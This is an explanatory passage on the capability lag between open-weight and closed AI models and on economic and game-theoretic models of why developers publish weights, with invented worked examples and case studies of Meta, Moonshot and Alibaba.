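These comparisons cover only released models. Anthropic, for instance, declined to make Mythos available to the public. If closed companies hold their best models back for longer, the measured lag can shrink without any progress by open developers. Forecasts that use the measured lag to predict when a privately held capability will reach the public will then be too early.

The date of an open release can mislead in the same direction, because developers often launch a model as a service before they publish its weights. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. According to RedMonk, the delay is usually 10 to 14 days for Chinese models and often a hundred days or more for US models. A hundred-day delay could nearly double a lag of several months, while an eleven-day delay like K3's would hardly change it.

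The measured lag also depends on whether one follows the best open model or a typical one. Epoch AI's figure is an average over days, using the best open model on each day. That is sensible for studying misuse, because anyone can choose the strongest model they can run. A hospital that already relies on a particular open model may be much further behind.

### "Less than one year"

Official reports give a looser estimate. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) says that open models lagged by less than one year and that the gap had shortened. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Epoch AI put the lag at six months to a year in 2025, and that the 2026 edition of the safety report repeated this estimate.

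"Less than one year" is an upper limit, so a lag of four months is consistent with it. It also allows for AISI's figure of 10 months on cyber tasks in 2025, and for private tests on which open models do worse. Reading it as "about a year" would be a mistake. Dickson's one-year lag, for example, is two to three times as long as Epoch AI's estimates for 2026.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an essay based on a test called WeirdML, finds that open developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4, which they did with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Then, in September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1-preview, its first model to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open model of this kind, followed four months later but did not fully catch up.

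That history is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's average lag of three months since January 2023, a period that includes the long wait for an open model as capable as GPT-4. The difference probably comes from the choice of tests and from how close an open model must come to count as having caught up. This is a reason to distrust accounts in which the lag falls smoothly from a year to four months, since part of the fall may come from comparing different methods.

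### Downloading a model and running it

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few can run it on their own machines because it has 2.8 trillion weights. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, almost four times that of Llama 3.1 405B at one byte per weight. The model consists largely of 896 specialised parts, called experts, and uses 16 of them for each token, so only 104 billion weights are active at a time. This saves computation but not much memory, because the next token may need different experts.

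Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the processors that run AI models, according to Hyperstack, a company that rents out accelerators. A large group of closely connected accelerators serves this kind of model more efficiently. The minimum is one machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, or sixteen of the older B200s, according to the guide for vLLM, a widely used program for running models. Hyperstack reports that it got K3 working for $64 an hour on spot terms, a cheap rental that the provider can interrupt.

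At that price, the 64 accelerators cost $320 for five hours and about $46,000 for a month of continuous use, so they are an obstacle mainly for a company that wants to serve many customers. Commey accounts for the hardware in his model by setting one date for obtaining the weights and a later one for effective use, and he mentions K3 as a case where the two dates differ.

Users can also pay a hosting company to run an open model for them. AISI's cost figures describe this kind of use. One run on a cyber range with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared the cost of short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

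| Pair | Closed model, per task | Open model, per task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

These figures are calculated from the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so the real cost of computing may differ. The figures for the range are prices per run, regardless of what the run achieved. DeepSeek V4-Pro was 70 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones but did not get as far, and cheaper runs don't help an attacker who needs a step that the model can't do. The prices per task are the better comparison because both models succeeded at the tasks.

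Open-weight models aren't always cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, and did not offer it as a discount substitute for closed models. According to RedMonk, K3 still costs roughly half as much as Claude Opus 4.8. But once the weights are public, other companies can offer the same model, so the cost of renting accelerators limits what the developer can charge.

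All of these lags end when an open model appears. They don't measure how long an attacker waits, because an attacker may get the capability earlier by another route or use it much later.

### What could widen or close the lag

Most leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and US export controls restrict the AI chips they can buy, so limited computing power should hold them back. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 10²⁵ operations to train V4-Pro. It estimates that GPT-5 took about seven times as many, but marks that figure as speculative.

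The effect of an accelerator shortage on capability is less clear. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, with about 1/86 of the estimated training compute. At the rate Pilz and colleagues used, algorithmic progress over the six and a half months between the two releases would account for less than a twofold difference in compute. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. Even so, a follower has evidently matched an older frontier model with far less compute, so a shortage of accelerators need not cause an equally large lag in capability.

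Distillation could be part of the explanation. US companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models, though RedMonk calls the accusations unsubstantiated. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 is so much weaker than US models at cyber exploits. That would make sense if the closed services refuse to write exploits, since a rival then has few examples to copy. If so, closed developers could make open models lag further in dangerous skills by blocking those answers or keeping a model from the public, even while open models kept up in other areas.

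AI-assisted research could widen or narrow the gap between open and closed models, depending on whether open developers have research models as good as the leader's. If closed developers pull ahead by keeping their best research models to themselves, published estimates of the lag will be slow to reflect it because they exclude unreleased models.

The lag also depends on a handful of companies continuing to publish. If they all stopped at once, it would grow by a day every day. Meta, which once released the leading open models, kept Muse Spark closed in 2026, though it later promised to open it. Moonshot attached a more restrictive licence to K3 than to K2. Alibaba moved partly the other way, publishing a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence but placing commercial restrictions on the much larger version. When a single developer stops releasing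 weights, the effect on the lag depends on the next-best open model. Had Moonshot kept K3's weights private, the best open model in the joint cyber tests would have been GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 of the simulated attack, while K3 reached step 17. Another developer might have made up that difference within months.

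## Why would a developer in a race give its model away?

A developer that publishes its weights gives its competitors the result of an expensive training run for free. In an April 2026 paper, Mladenovic and colleagues model when this is still the better move for a developer in a race. Their model rests on one trade-off: outsiders help a developer that releases its weights, but rivals also learn from what it publishes.

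### The payoff from opening

Each developer has a position, a single number for how advanced its research is. The baseline position of developer i, written dᵢ, combines where it started and the progress it makes by itself. The developer then opens its model (aᵢ = 1) or keeps it closed (aᵢ = 0). Opening has two effects:

- The developer gains progress δᵢ from outsiders, who may fix bugs or extend the model. A better reputation may also help it recruit researchers.
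- Each rival j gains progress Δᵢⱼ by studying the model and building on it.

A developer's final position is its baseline, plus its own gain if it opens, plus whatever it learns from rivals that open:

μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σⱼ Δⱼᵢaⱼ

Its payoff is its own position minus that of its best rival:

uᵢ = μᵢ − max μⱼ (over all rivals j)

A developer that advances by 1 therefore gains nothing if its best rival also advances by 1.

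What a developer learns from other releases doesn't depend on its own choice, so it drops out of the decision. Developer i opens when

δᵢ > max μⱼ (if i opens) − max μⱼ (if i stays closed)

The developer releases its model's weights when it gains more from the release than the release improves its strongest competitor's position. It keeps them closed when it gains less, and it is indifferent when the two are equal.

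Suppose three developers have baseline positions of 10, 8 and 5, and each would gain 1 by releasing its weights. The table gives each developer's payoffs if the other two stay closed. All the numbers are invented.

| Developer | Baseline | Gain to its best rival if it opens | Payoff if closed | Payoff if open | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | Closed |
| Second | 8 | 0.6 | −2 | −1.6 | Open |
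| Third | 5 | 0.3 | −5 | −4.3 | Open |

If the third developer opens its model, it rises from 5 to 6 and the leader rises from 10 to 10.3. The second developer also gains 0.5, but this doesn't affect the third developer's payoff because the second is still behind the leader. If the leader opened its model, it would rise to 11 and the second developer would rise to 9.5, so the leader's lead would shrink from 2 to 1.5.

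These three choices are also a Nash equilibrium. When the second and third developers both open their models, the leader is at 10.9 and the second developer is at 9.5. Both releases help the leader, but its advantage falls to 1.4. Opening its own model would reduce that advantage to 0.9.

### When the strongest rival changes

With only two developers, each compares its own gain from a release with its rival's gain. With three or more, a release can change which rival is strongest. Suppose the third developer's release gave the second 3.5 instead of 0.5. The second would move from 8 to 11.5 and overtake the leader, which would be at 10.3. The strongest rival's position would then rise by 1.5, from 10 to 11.5, while the third developer would gain only 1, so it would stay closed. Comparing its gain only with the leader's gain of 0.3 would wrongly predict a release.

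Mladenovic and colleagues acknowledge that this makes predictions very sensitive to errors in the numbers. They offer a cruder test that doesn't require knowing anyone's position. A developer opens its model if its own gain from doing so is larger than every rival's, and stays closed if its gain is smaller than every rival's. (The printed formula has its subscripts reversed, so it compares a developer's own gain with what it receives from others.) If the developer's gain falls between its rivals' smallest and largest gains, the answer depends on who is ahead.

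### Why trailing developers open first

According to the paper, if every developer starts out closed, the one with a reason to release its model is well behind the leaders. The leaders would probably learn little from the release, while the developer may benefit a good deal from outside help and a better reputation.

This conclusion depends on the assumption about gains, because the condition for opening doesn't include the developer's own position. In the example, the third developer would still open from a position of 2, or even from 12, as the new leader, if the gains stayed the same. A trailing developer with a cheaper training method than the leaders might teach them more than it gained, and would then stay closed. This case is less likely because published weights reveal only part of such a method.

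A developer far behind may also gain little from outsiders' work on its model. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that 1% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, account for 99% of downloads, and that users soon move on to newer models. Few people will put much work into a model that is well behind the best open one. The developer most likely to open its model is therefore one strong enough to attract outsiders but too far behind for the leaders to learn much from it.

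The paper describes the race as winner-takes-all, but under its formula a developer gains by narrowing a gap even if it still loses. If only first place counted, raising the third developer's payoff from −5 to −4.3 would be worth nothing, and the developer would need some other reason to release its model.

A developer may give its model away because openness can increase its profit. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes developers competing over two periods, with openness raising profit in the first. A developer that is certain to lose the second period opens fully to earn what it can beforehand, and one that is certain to win also chooses more openness. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to hold back when a release could decide who wins. On this account, today's leaders keep their weights private because they don't consider their lead safe.

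### Partial openness

The second half of Mladenovic and colleagues' analysis covers the graded game, in which the degree of openness scales a developer's own gain and its rivals' gains alike. As long as the same rival stays strongest, each extra bit of openness changes the payoff at a constant rate, the developer's own gain minus that rival's gain. If the rate is positive, the developer opens further, and if it is negative, it opens less. It therefore ends up fully open or fully closed, unless more openness would bring a different rival to the front. (If the two gains are exactly equal, it doesn't care.)

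The case in which the third developer's release gives the second up to 3.5 is such an exception. Up to an openness of 0.625, the leader remains the strongest rival and gains more slowly than the third developer. Beyond that point, the second developer is the strongest rival and gains much faster. The third developer therefore does best by stopping at 0.625, where both rivals are at about 10.19. Its payoff there is about −4.56, compared with −5 for staying closed and −5.5 for opening fully. In the yes-or-no game, it would have published nothing.

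The main result for this version is that there is always an equilibrium in which no developer chooses at random, which the paper can't guarantee for the yes-or-no game. The proof relies on the payoff changing smoothly enough and having no second peak, so a tiny change by a rival never forces a developer to jump to a very different degree of openness. There can still be several equilibria, and the result doesn't show which one will occur.

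Real developers don't have to reduce both gains together. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists the conditions that developers attach to their weights. For example, the licences of Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Researchers can still improve the model freely, so the developer should keep most of the outside help. Such a clause protects the developer's income better than its position in the race, because rival laboratories can still study the weights. Lambert notes that courts have yet to test many of these licence terms.

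### Predicting the choices of many developers

It is easy to check whether a given set of choices is an equilibrium, but there may be many sets to check. Three developers have 8 possible combinations of open and closed, ten have 1,024, and thirty have more than a billion. Mladenovic and colleagues prove that deciding whether any equilibrium exists besides the one in which everybody stays closed is NP-hard, so a method that quickly solved every such game would also solve a large family of problems with no known quick method.

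The proof turns a logic puzzle into a release game. The puzzle is to decide whether a list of variables can be set to true or false so that a list of conditions holds. Each variable becomes a developer, with "true" as open and "false" as closed, and the payoffs make finding an equilibrium as hard as solving the puzzle. The construction needs some releases to set some rivals back. If every release helped rivals or left them unaffected, as one would normally expect, the problem might be easier.

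The main obstacle to applying the game to the actual AI race is getting the data. A game with ten developers needs 110 numbers: 10 baselines, 10 own gains and 90 gains from one developer to another. With twenty developers it needs 420. A small error in these numbers can change which rival is strongest and make the prediction wrong, and faster computation would not fix that. The difficulty of the computation hardly matters, because at most a few dozen developers are near the frontier and the paper shows how to write the game as a mixed-integer program, a kind of problem with yes-or-no variables that standard software can solve for small cases.

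### Private choices and total progress

The paper also covers when developers' own choices maximise total progress, the sum of everyone's positions. If no release sets anyone back, each one adds to the total, which is therefore highest when every developer releases its model. Developers will all choose to do so only if each of them, including the leader, gains at least as much as its release adds to its strongest rival's position. The paper's condition only restates when each developer's choice is an equilibrium choice, so it doesn't guarantee the maximum.

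In the example, suppose the leader's release would also give the third developer 2 units of progress, and the second developer's release gives the third 0.8. The three developers' total progress is 27.2 units when only the second and third release their models and 31.7 when all three do. The leader stays closed to avoid losing 0.5 from its own payoff, which reduces the total by 4.5. The loss is largest when the developer that stays closed is the one whose release would help the others most.

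A government could try to close the gap by rewarding openness. The European Union's AI Act exempts some open models from certain requirements, which saves their developers money they can spend on research. In the example, an exemption worth 0.2 units of progress would not persuade the leader to release its model, and it would reward the other two developers for releases they would have made anyway. The leader would release its model only if the exemption were worth more than 0.5 units. Mladenovic and colleagues therefore argue that such rules should account for developers' positions in the race.

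Total progress is a poor measure of what is good for society. If three companies learn the same technique, the total counts it three times, although users may benefit only once. It also treats a gain in the ability to write malware like a gain in the ability to diagnose disease. Somebody who thinks AI is advancing too fast for safety research to keep up would count part of the total as harm. The paper defends the measure by appealing to the tradition in economics of adding up people's utilities, but the measure adds up developers' positions and leaves out everyone else.

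### Who published weights in 2025 and 2026

The broad pattern of releases fits the model. On 1 September 2026, the four highest-ranked models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index were closed and the next four were open, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models private, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, which trail them, have released strong open models. Amazon did the same in December with Ergo, which scored 65.4 out of 100 on tasks that Amazon kept out of the training data, compared with 85.3 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 80.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Amazon, 2026).

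Even so, it can be hard to say who is trailing. On a coding test called DeepSWE, Amazon found Moonshot's open Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of both of those closed models, but it scored only 58.6 on Amazon's private tasks. The model of the race gives each developer a single position, so its prediction for Moonshot could depend on which test is used.

Other motives would also produce the pattern, even if outsiders did not speed up the developer's research. A leader that sells access to its model would give its product away by publishing the weights, whereas a follower has less to lose. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* adds that Nvidia sells the processors that open models run on, and that Meta earns its money from advertising. Amazon's stated reason is that customers want control over the models they use.

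Alibaba is a harder case. Jordamøn's *The open-source runway* (2026) reports that over 290,000 developers had built 113,000 variations on its open Qwen models, so few companies had more outside activity to draw on. Yet Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, when it was behind the US leaders. It also withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max in late 2026 and promised only smaller open versions, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes the Chinese closures of spring 2026 to the need for revenue, which the model's payoff does not include.

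One could defend the model by assuming that those variations did little for Alibaba's own research, or that Alibaba's most important race is against other Chinese companies, where it is close to the front. Either assumption might be right. But if an analyst can choose the gains and the rivals after seeing the decision, the model can be made to fit almost any decision, so the fit is little evidence for the model.

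The model also poorly describes companies that publish one system and withhold a better one. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 and kept its strongest models closed. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Partial openness is common in practice, but in the graded game it occurs only when a release would change the strongest rival or when two gains are exactly equal. A version in which each developer decides separately whether to release an old model and a new one would be closer to what companies do.

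### Time, misuse and the size of the gains

The game has only one round, so it leaves out the release date. Testing for equilibrium also means checking whether an open developer would prefer to be closed, but a real developer can make that switch only for its next model. Outside help takes time to arrive, so if users abandon a model within months, its developer may learn little from them before it has to start training the next one.

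Misuse doesn't enter the payoff either, although it seems to concern developers. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot all strengthened the security of their latest models after incidents that raised concerns about open weights. One could subtract an expected loss due to misuse from the developer's own gain. In the example, the third developer would stop publishing if that loss exceeded 0.7 units of progress. But the loss would include only harm that the developer expects to suffer itself, through fines or a damaged reputation.

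Nobody has measured δᵢ or Δᵢⱼ, which is the most serious gap. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, who described real but mostly indirect benefits. People adapt a released model without working with its original developers, and they tend to give feedback in response to problems. Outsiders rarely contribute directly to the software for training models because few have the expertise. An interviewee from the research institute Ai2 said an outside study of "glitch tokens", pieces of text that make models fail, had led to improvements in the institute's own models. Researchers can trace such failures more easily when the training data are public, so a developer that publishes only weights may gain less.

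The closest thing to a measurement comes from corporate science. In *Bread Upon the Waters*, Shvadron (2025) studied the scientific papers of listed US companies from 1990 to 2012. Promising papers attract both outside researchers and company money, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Shvadron therefore used the fact that some papers got more attention because they happened to appear in the same journal issue as work by famous scientists. When outsiders built more on a company's papers, the company went on to invest more in science, obtained better results from patenting and kept more of its researchers. Companies' patents directly cited only 7% of their own papers, but indirectly cited another 33% through outside research that built on those papers.

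This supports the idea that δᵢ can be positive, though papers are different from weights and the study doesn't compare the company's gain with its strongest rival's. The benefits were larger for companies with their own research capabilities and intellectual property in the field. The leading AI developers have plenty of both, so they may gain more from openness than the trailing developers that are supposed to open first.

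Evidence on what rivals gain is anecdotal. Thorbecke's *Why China can't quit 'open' AI* describes how the coding company Cursor built Composer 2 partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor clearly benefited, but in the model of the race, Moonshot loses nothing unless Cursor becomes its strongest rival.

The gain from a release may depend on what else is open, because outsiders have to divide their attention when several good models are available. Mladenovic and colleagues instead assume that each release contributes a set amount. Outsiders may also act strategically. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) cites a result by Xu and colleagues in which a partly open model leads the first companies that adapt it to hold back effort so they can compete better with companies that adapt it later. The adapted model is then worse, and the original developer, the adapting companies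 and the customers all end up worse off than if the model had stayed closed.

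## When does a company start or stop releasing weights?

Meta published the weights of its Llama models from 2023 on, kept their successor, Muse Spark, private in April 2026, and released the weights of a later version that October. A game in which each developer decides only once can't describe such reversals. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025), where GPT stands for "general-purpose technology", lets a company decide in every period whether to publish its model or wait. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, a developer sets its price and openness while it has the market to itself, knowing that a competitor will arrive.

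### Publish now or wait

The company in Habibi's model owns a language model of quality q and a share m of all the applications that could use one. Other companies own the rest and can use a free model of quality q_B.

While the company keeps its model closed, it can sell other companies access to it, and it earns more the further its model is ahead of the free one. If it publishes the model, it permanently loses that revenue, but outsiders improve the model, which makes the company's own applications more profitable.

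The value of the published model is

V_open(q) = max [F + β V_open(q′)], where q′ = q + ψK + φK_out

F is this period's profit from the company's own applications, K is the computing power it uses in them, and K_out is the computing power that outsiders use with the model. ψ and φ determine how much this use improves the model for the next period. β is the discount factor. At 0.9, a dollar next period counts as 90 cents today.

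The value of the closed model is

V_closed(q, q_B) = max [F + R + β max{V_open(q′), V_closed(q′, q_B′)}], where q′ = q + ψK and q_B′ = q_B + φK_B

R is the revenue from selling access, and K_B is the computing power that people use to improve the free model. The second "max" represents a closed company's right to decide again in the next period whether to publish. Once a company has published, it can't go back.

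The company publishes when V_open is larger than V_closed. Habibi proves that if the two values are equal at some quality above the free model's, the company publishes below that quality and stays closed above it. The larger its lead over the free model, the more revenue it gives up by publishing. In his simulations, the largest lead at which the company still publishes is a roughly constant percentage of the free model's quality. If outsiders contribute too little, the company stays closed even when it is barely ahead.

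A company has the most reason to release weights when it owns a moderate share of its model's applications, because it then gains more from outside improvements. A company with few applications has little use for a better model and would rather sell access. A company that owns most of the applications improves the model so quickly itself that outsiders add little. Habibi points out that even the largest technology companies own only a modest share of everything a language model could be used for, so releasing weights may be profitable for them.

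A company's lead also affects what it wants from the open-source community. It benefits from outsiders who are good at improving published models when its lead is small, but with a large lead it would gain from making outsiders less effective, for example by lobbying for restrictions.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a closed model earns 10 in the first period and its profit falls by 2 in each later period as free alternatives catch up. If the company publishes the model, it earns 3 a period from related sales, such as hosting and support. With a discount factor β of 0.9, that income has a present value of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30.

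| Period | Closed profit | Value of staying closed for now | Value of publishing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 44.7 | 30 | Wait |
| 2 | 8 | 38.5 | 30 | Wait |
| 3 | 6 | 33.9 | 30 | Wait |
| 4 | 4 | 31 | 30 | Wait |
| 5 | 2 | 29 | 30 | Publish |

The third column comes from working backwards. In the fourth period, earning 4 and publishing one period later is worth 4 + 0.9 × 30 = 31, which is more than the 30 from publishing immediately, so the company waits. In the fifth period, waiting is worth 2 + 0.9 × 30 = 29, so the company publishes.

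Launching a better model postpones the release of weights. If the company launches one in the fifth period and closed profit returns to 10, the decline starts again and the company publishes the weights in the ninth period. If it launches a better model every four periods, it never publishes the weights of its latest model.

The prospect of a better model can be enough to make a company delay releasing weights. Suppose the company expects a better model in the sixth period, and publishing in the fifth would also give away the new model's advantage. If it waits, it earns only 2 in the fifth period but then has a model worth 44.7, so waiting is worth 2 + 0.9 × 44.7 = 42.2. It would wait even if it had only one opportunity to get the better model, with about an 8% chance of success.

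A company can often publish the weights of its old model while selling the new one. By the time the new model is out, free alternatives have caught up with the old one, so the company loses few sales by publishing it. Waiting to publish makes more sense if the old weights would help rivals copy the new model.

The example also leaves out outsiders' improvements. If income from the published model started at 3 and grew by 5% a period, publishing would be worth about 54.5 and the company would publish in the fourth period.

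### Evidence on lead and patience

Habibi compared 86 language models and found that the further a model was ahead of the best open model, the less likely its developer was to release its weights. For every 10 points of lead on MMLU, a widely used test scored out of 100, the chance of release was 10 to 11 percentage points lower. Once he took the lead into account, a model's absolute score made almost no difference. Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to release weights than other for-profit developers with a similar lead.

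Both results are consistent with his model, but they are correlations in a small sample. Developers may also keep their best models closed because they consider them dangerous, which would produce the same relationship.

Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate a related model in *Competing for the Future of AI* using Hugging Face data. They conclude that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost. Developers must therefore expect to recover the rest later, when what they learn from other people's use of the model improves their next generation of models.

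This estimate is indirect. Jamison and Yu assume that developers choose the level of openness that is best for them, and calculate how large the future benefits must be to justify that choice. If a company published its weights out of conviction or by mistake, they would count its reason for doing so as an expected future benefit.

If releasing weights costs a company sales now but brings gains later, the decision depends heavily on how much the company values those later gains. Suppose publishing costs 10 in lost sales, brings in 4 immediately and adds 1 in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later gains are worth 9, so the total gain is 13 and the company publishes. At 0.8, the later gains are worth 4, so the total is 8 and it doesn't publish. A developer that runs short of money may value later gains less, and so could stop publishing even if nothing about its models or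 its rivals had changed.

### Openness and keeping customers

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, a 2025 paper revised in November 2026, focuses on customers and leaves out any lead in capability. An established developer (the incumbent) supplies a model to a deployer, a company that adapts it into an application. In the second period, an entrant offers an equally capable model at a low price, and the deployer can switch.

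Openness helps the deployer adapt the incumbent's model now, but it also makes switching to the entrant's model easier later, because the deployer can reuse published tools and configurations. Experience makes switching harder, because the more the deployer has worked with the incumbent's model, the more knowledge of that model's strengths and failures it would lose.

The deployer's adaptation effort in the first period is

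Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁)/(2c)

where η₁ is the incumbent's openness, θ is the deployer's revenue per unit of use, w₁ is the incumbent's fee and c is the difficulty of adaptation. The deployer stays with the incumbent in the second period if

kQ₁ ≥ η₁

The number k measures how much experience with the incumbent's model reduces later costs. The deployer stays if that experience is worth at least as much as the help openness gives it in switching.

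The incumbent has three strategies to choose from:

- Harvest: charge a high fee, open the model fully and accept that the deployer will leave.
- Defend: charge a high fee, but restrict openness enough to keep the deployer.
- Dominate: charge a low fee so that the deployer uses the model heavily and gains experience, which allows more openness without losing it.

The next table gives the equations' solutions for one of the paper's illustrative cases, with θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5.

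| Value of experience (k) | Best strategy | First-period fee | Openness | Adaptation effort | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.9 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

Openness falls sharply when k passes 0.19 and the incumbent first finds it worthwhile to keep the deployer. It then rises slowly until k passes 0.24, when the incumbent cuts its fee and openness jumps. A company might therefore become less open as its customers grow more attached to its model, and more open again once they are firmly attached.

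A government that requires full openness can reduce total welfare, meaning the profits of all three companies plus the benefit to users. At k = 0.26, the requirement raises openness only from 1.41 to 1.5, but this makes the deployer leave the incumbent in the second period. The incumbent then has no reason to charge a low fee in the first period, so it raises the fee from 0.5 to 2.5, and adaptation effort falls from 5.4 to 3.1. The deployer can adapt the entrant's model more easily in the second period, but this gain is too small to make up for the loss, and total welfare falls by about 3%.

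The paper calls this an openness trap. With these numbers, it exists only for k between about 0.257 and 0.267, the highest value the analysis covers, and the loss never exceeds 9%. At k = 0.25, the same requirement raises welfare by about 6%. The trap can disappear if the deployer can transfer some of its experience to the entrant's model. The result shows that a requirement can lower welfare through its effect on prices, but it gives little reason to expect that it usually would.

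Subsidies can have a similar effect. If a government pays part of the deployer's fee, an incumbent that would have chosen Dominate may switch to Defend. It then becomes less open and raises its fee by more than the subsidy.

Openness in this model covers documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights, so a value of 0.33 doesn't show whether the weights are public. The incumbent can also charge a high fee for a fully open AI model, which is hard in practice if other companies can host the same weights. A licence that restricts commercial hosting, like Kimi K3's, makes such a fee more realistic.

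### Meta's reversals

Meta's early releases fit Habibi's explanation well. Meta offered LLaMA to researchers in February 2023 and released Llama 2 that July under a licence that allowed commercial use. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2023 that he didn't expect LLaMA to bring in much revenue soon and that he wanted to build the technology into every Meta product. Habibi's model omits another reason he gave, quoted in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*. He didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system that could restrict what it built.

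Meta's policy began to change in July 2025, when Zuckerberg hinted that the company would keep some future models private (Bellan, *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, 2025). In April 2026, Meta offered Muse Spark only through its website and app, and gave selected users a private preview of the API (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). Fortune (2026) noted that this made the model more restricted than rivals' paid models, although Meta hoped to open later versions.

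A larger lead could explain why Meta kept its new model closed. Meta said it could now match Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the training compute. But in Habibi's model, the reward for staying closed is revenue from selling access, and at first Meta sold almost no access. The decision makes more sense if Meta was waiting for later sales, like the company in the example that expects a better model.

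Meta did start selling access. The Decoder's *The company that made open weights mainstream now competes on discounts* reports that the cheapest tier of Muse Spark 1.2 cost 20 cents per million output tokens and required users to share their data. A low price that encourages use resembles the Dominate strategy, but here Meta gathers the data, whereas in the two-period model the deployer gains the experience.

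Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes it as a 30-billion-parameter model, distilled from the larger Muse, small enough to run locally and released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The same day, Meta promised to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). It did so on 15 October, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open and Muse Spark 1.2 are the same model. Meta's developer page also lists a newer Muse Spark 1.3, so Meta appears to have published an older version while keeping a newer one for its own service.

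By October, Meta had no clear lead over free rivals. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* reports that three Chinese models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8, scored higher than Muse Spark Open on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a coding test. That fits the prediction that a company publishes once its lead is gone. But in Habibi's model, nobody uses a published model that is worse than the free alternative, so Meta would gain nothing from releasing one. Muse Spark Open must be better at something else, or some users must want an American model.

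Zuckerberg gave public reasons for Meta's return to open weights. He criticised US restrictions that he said benefit foreign developers (Nolan, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, 2026). He has also argued that a few companies shouldn't control advanced AI (CNA, *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*). That second argument applied equally in April, when Meta withheld Muse Spark, so it can't explain the timing.

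### Other companies

OpenAI, which had published GPT-2 but not GPT-4, released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* cites this as an example of openness that varies across one company's products, since OpenAI's flagship models stayed closed. Habibi notes that Google also opens smaller models and withholds its largest. Mistral did the same in December 2023, when it published Mixtral 8x7B but offered a stronger model, Mistral Medium, only through its API. Habibi's model can explain each choice separately, because a weaker model probably has only a small lead over free alternatives, but it doesn't include the possibility that customers choose the company's free model over its paid one.

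Habibi's model fits the Chinese developers less well. It predicts that Moonshot and DeepSeek would sell access and keep their weights private, because they have few applications of their own compared with Meta or Google. Both have instead published their strongest models. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business and many applications, withheld Qwen4-Max. The effect of size that Habibi found among mostly American companies seems to be reversed among these three.

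Perhaps Moonshot and DeepSeek can't sell as much access to a closed model as an American company with an equally good one, because some foreign customers won't send them data. If a company's closed sales would be low anyway, it gives up little by releasing the weights, whatever its size.

Moonshot's K3 also looks like a case of Harvest, since its weights are public and its price is close to that of closed models. But Moonshot may intend to keep its customers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* warns that prices and openness alone don't show which strategy a company is following, because differences in capability or marketing could produce the same pattern.

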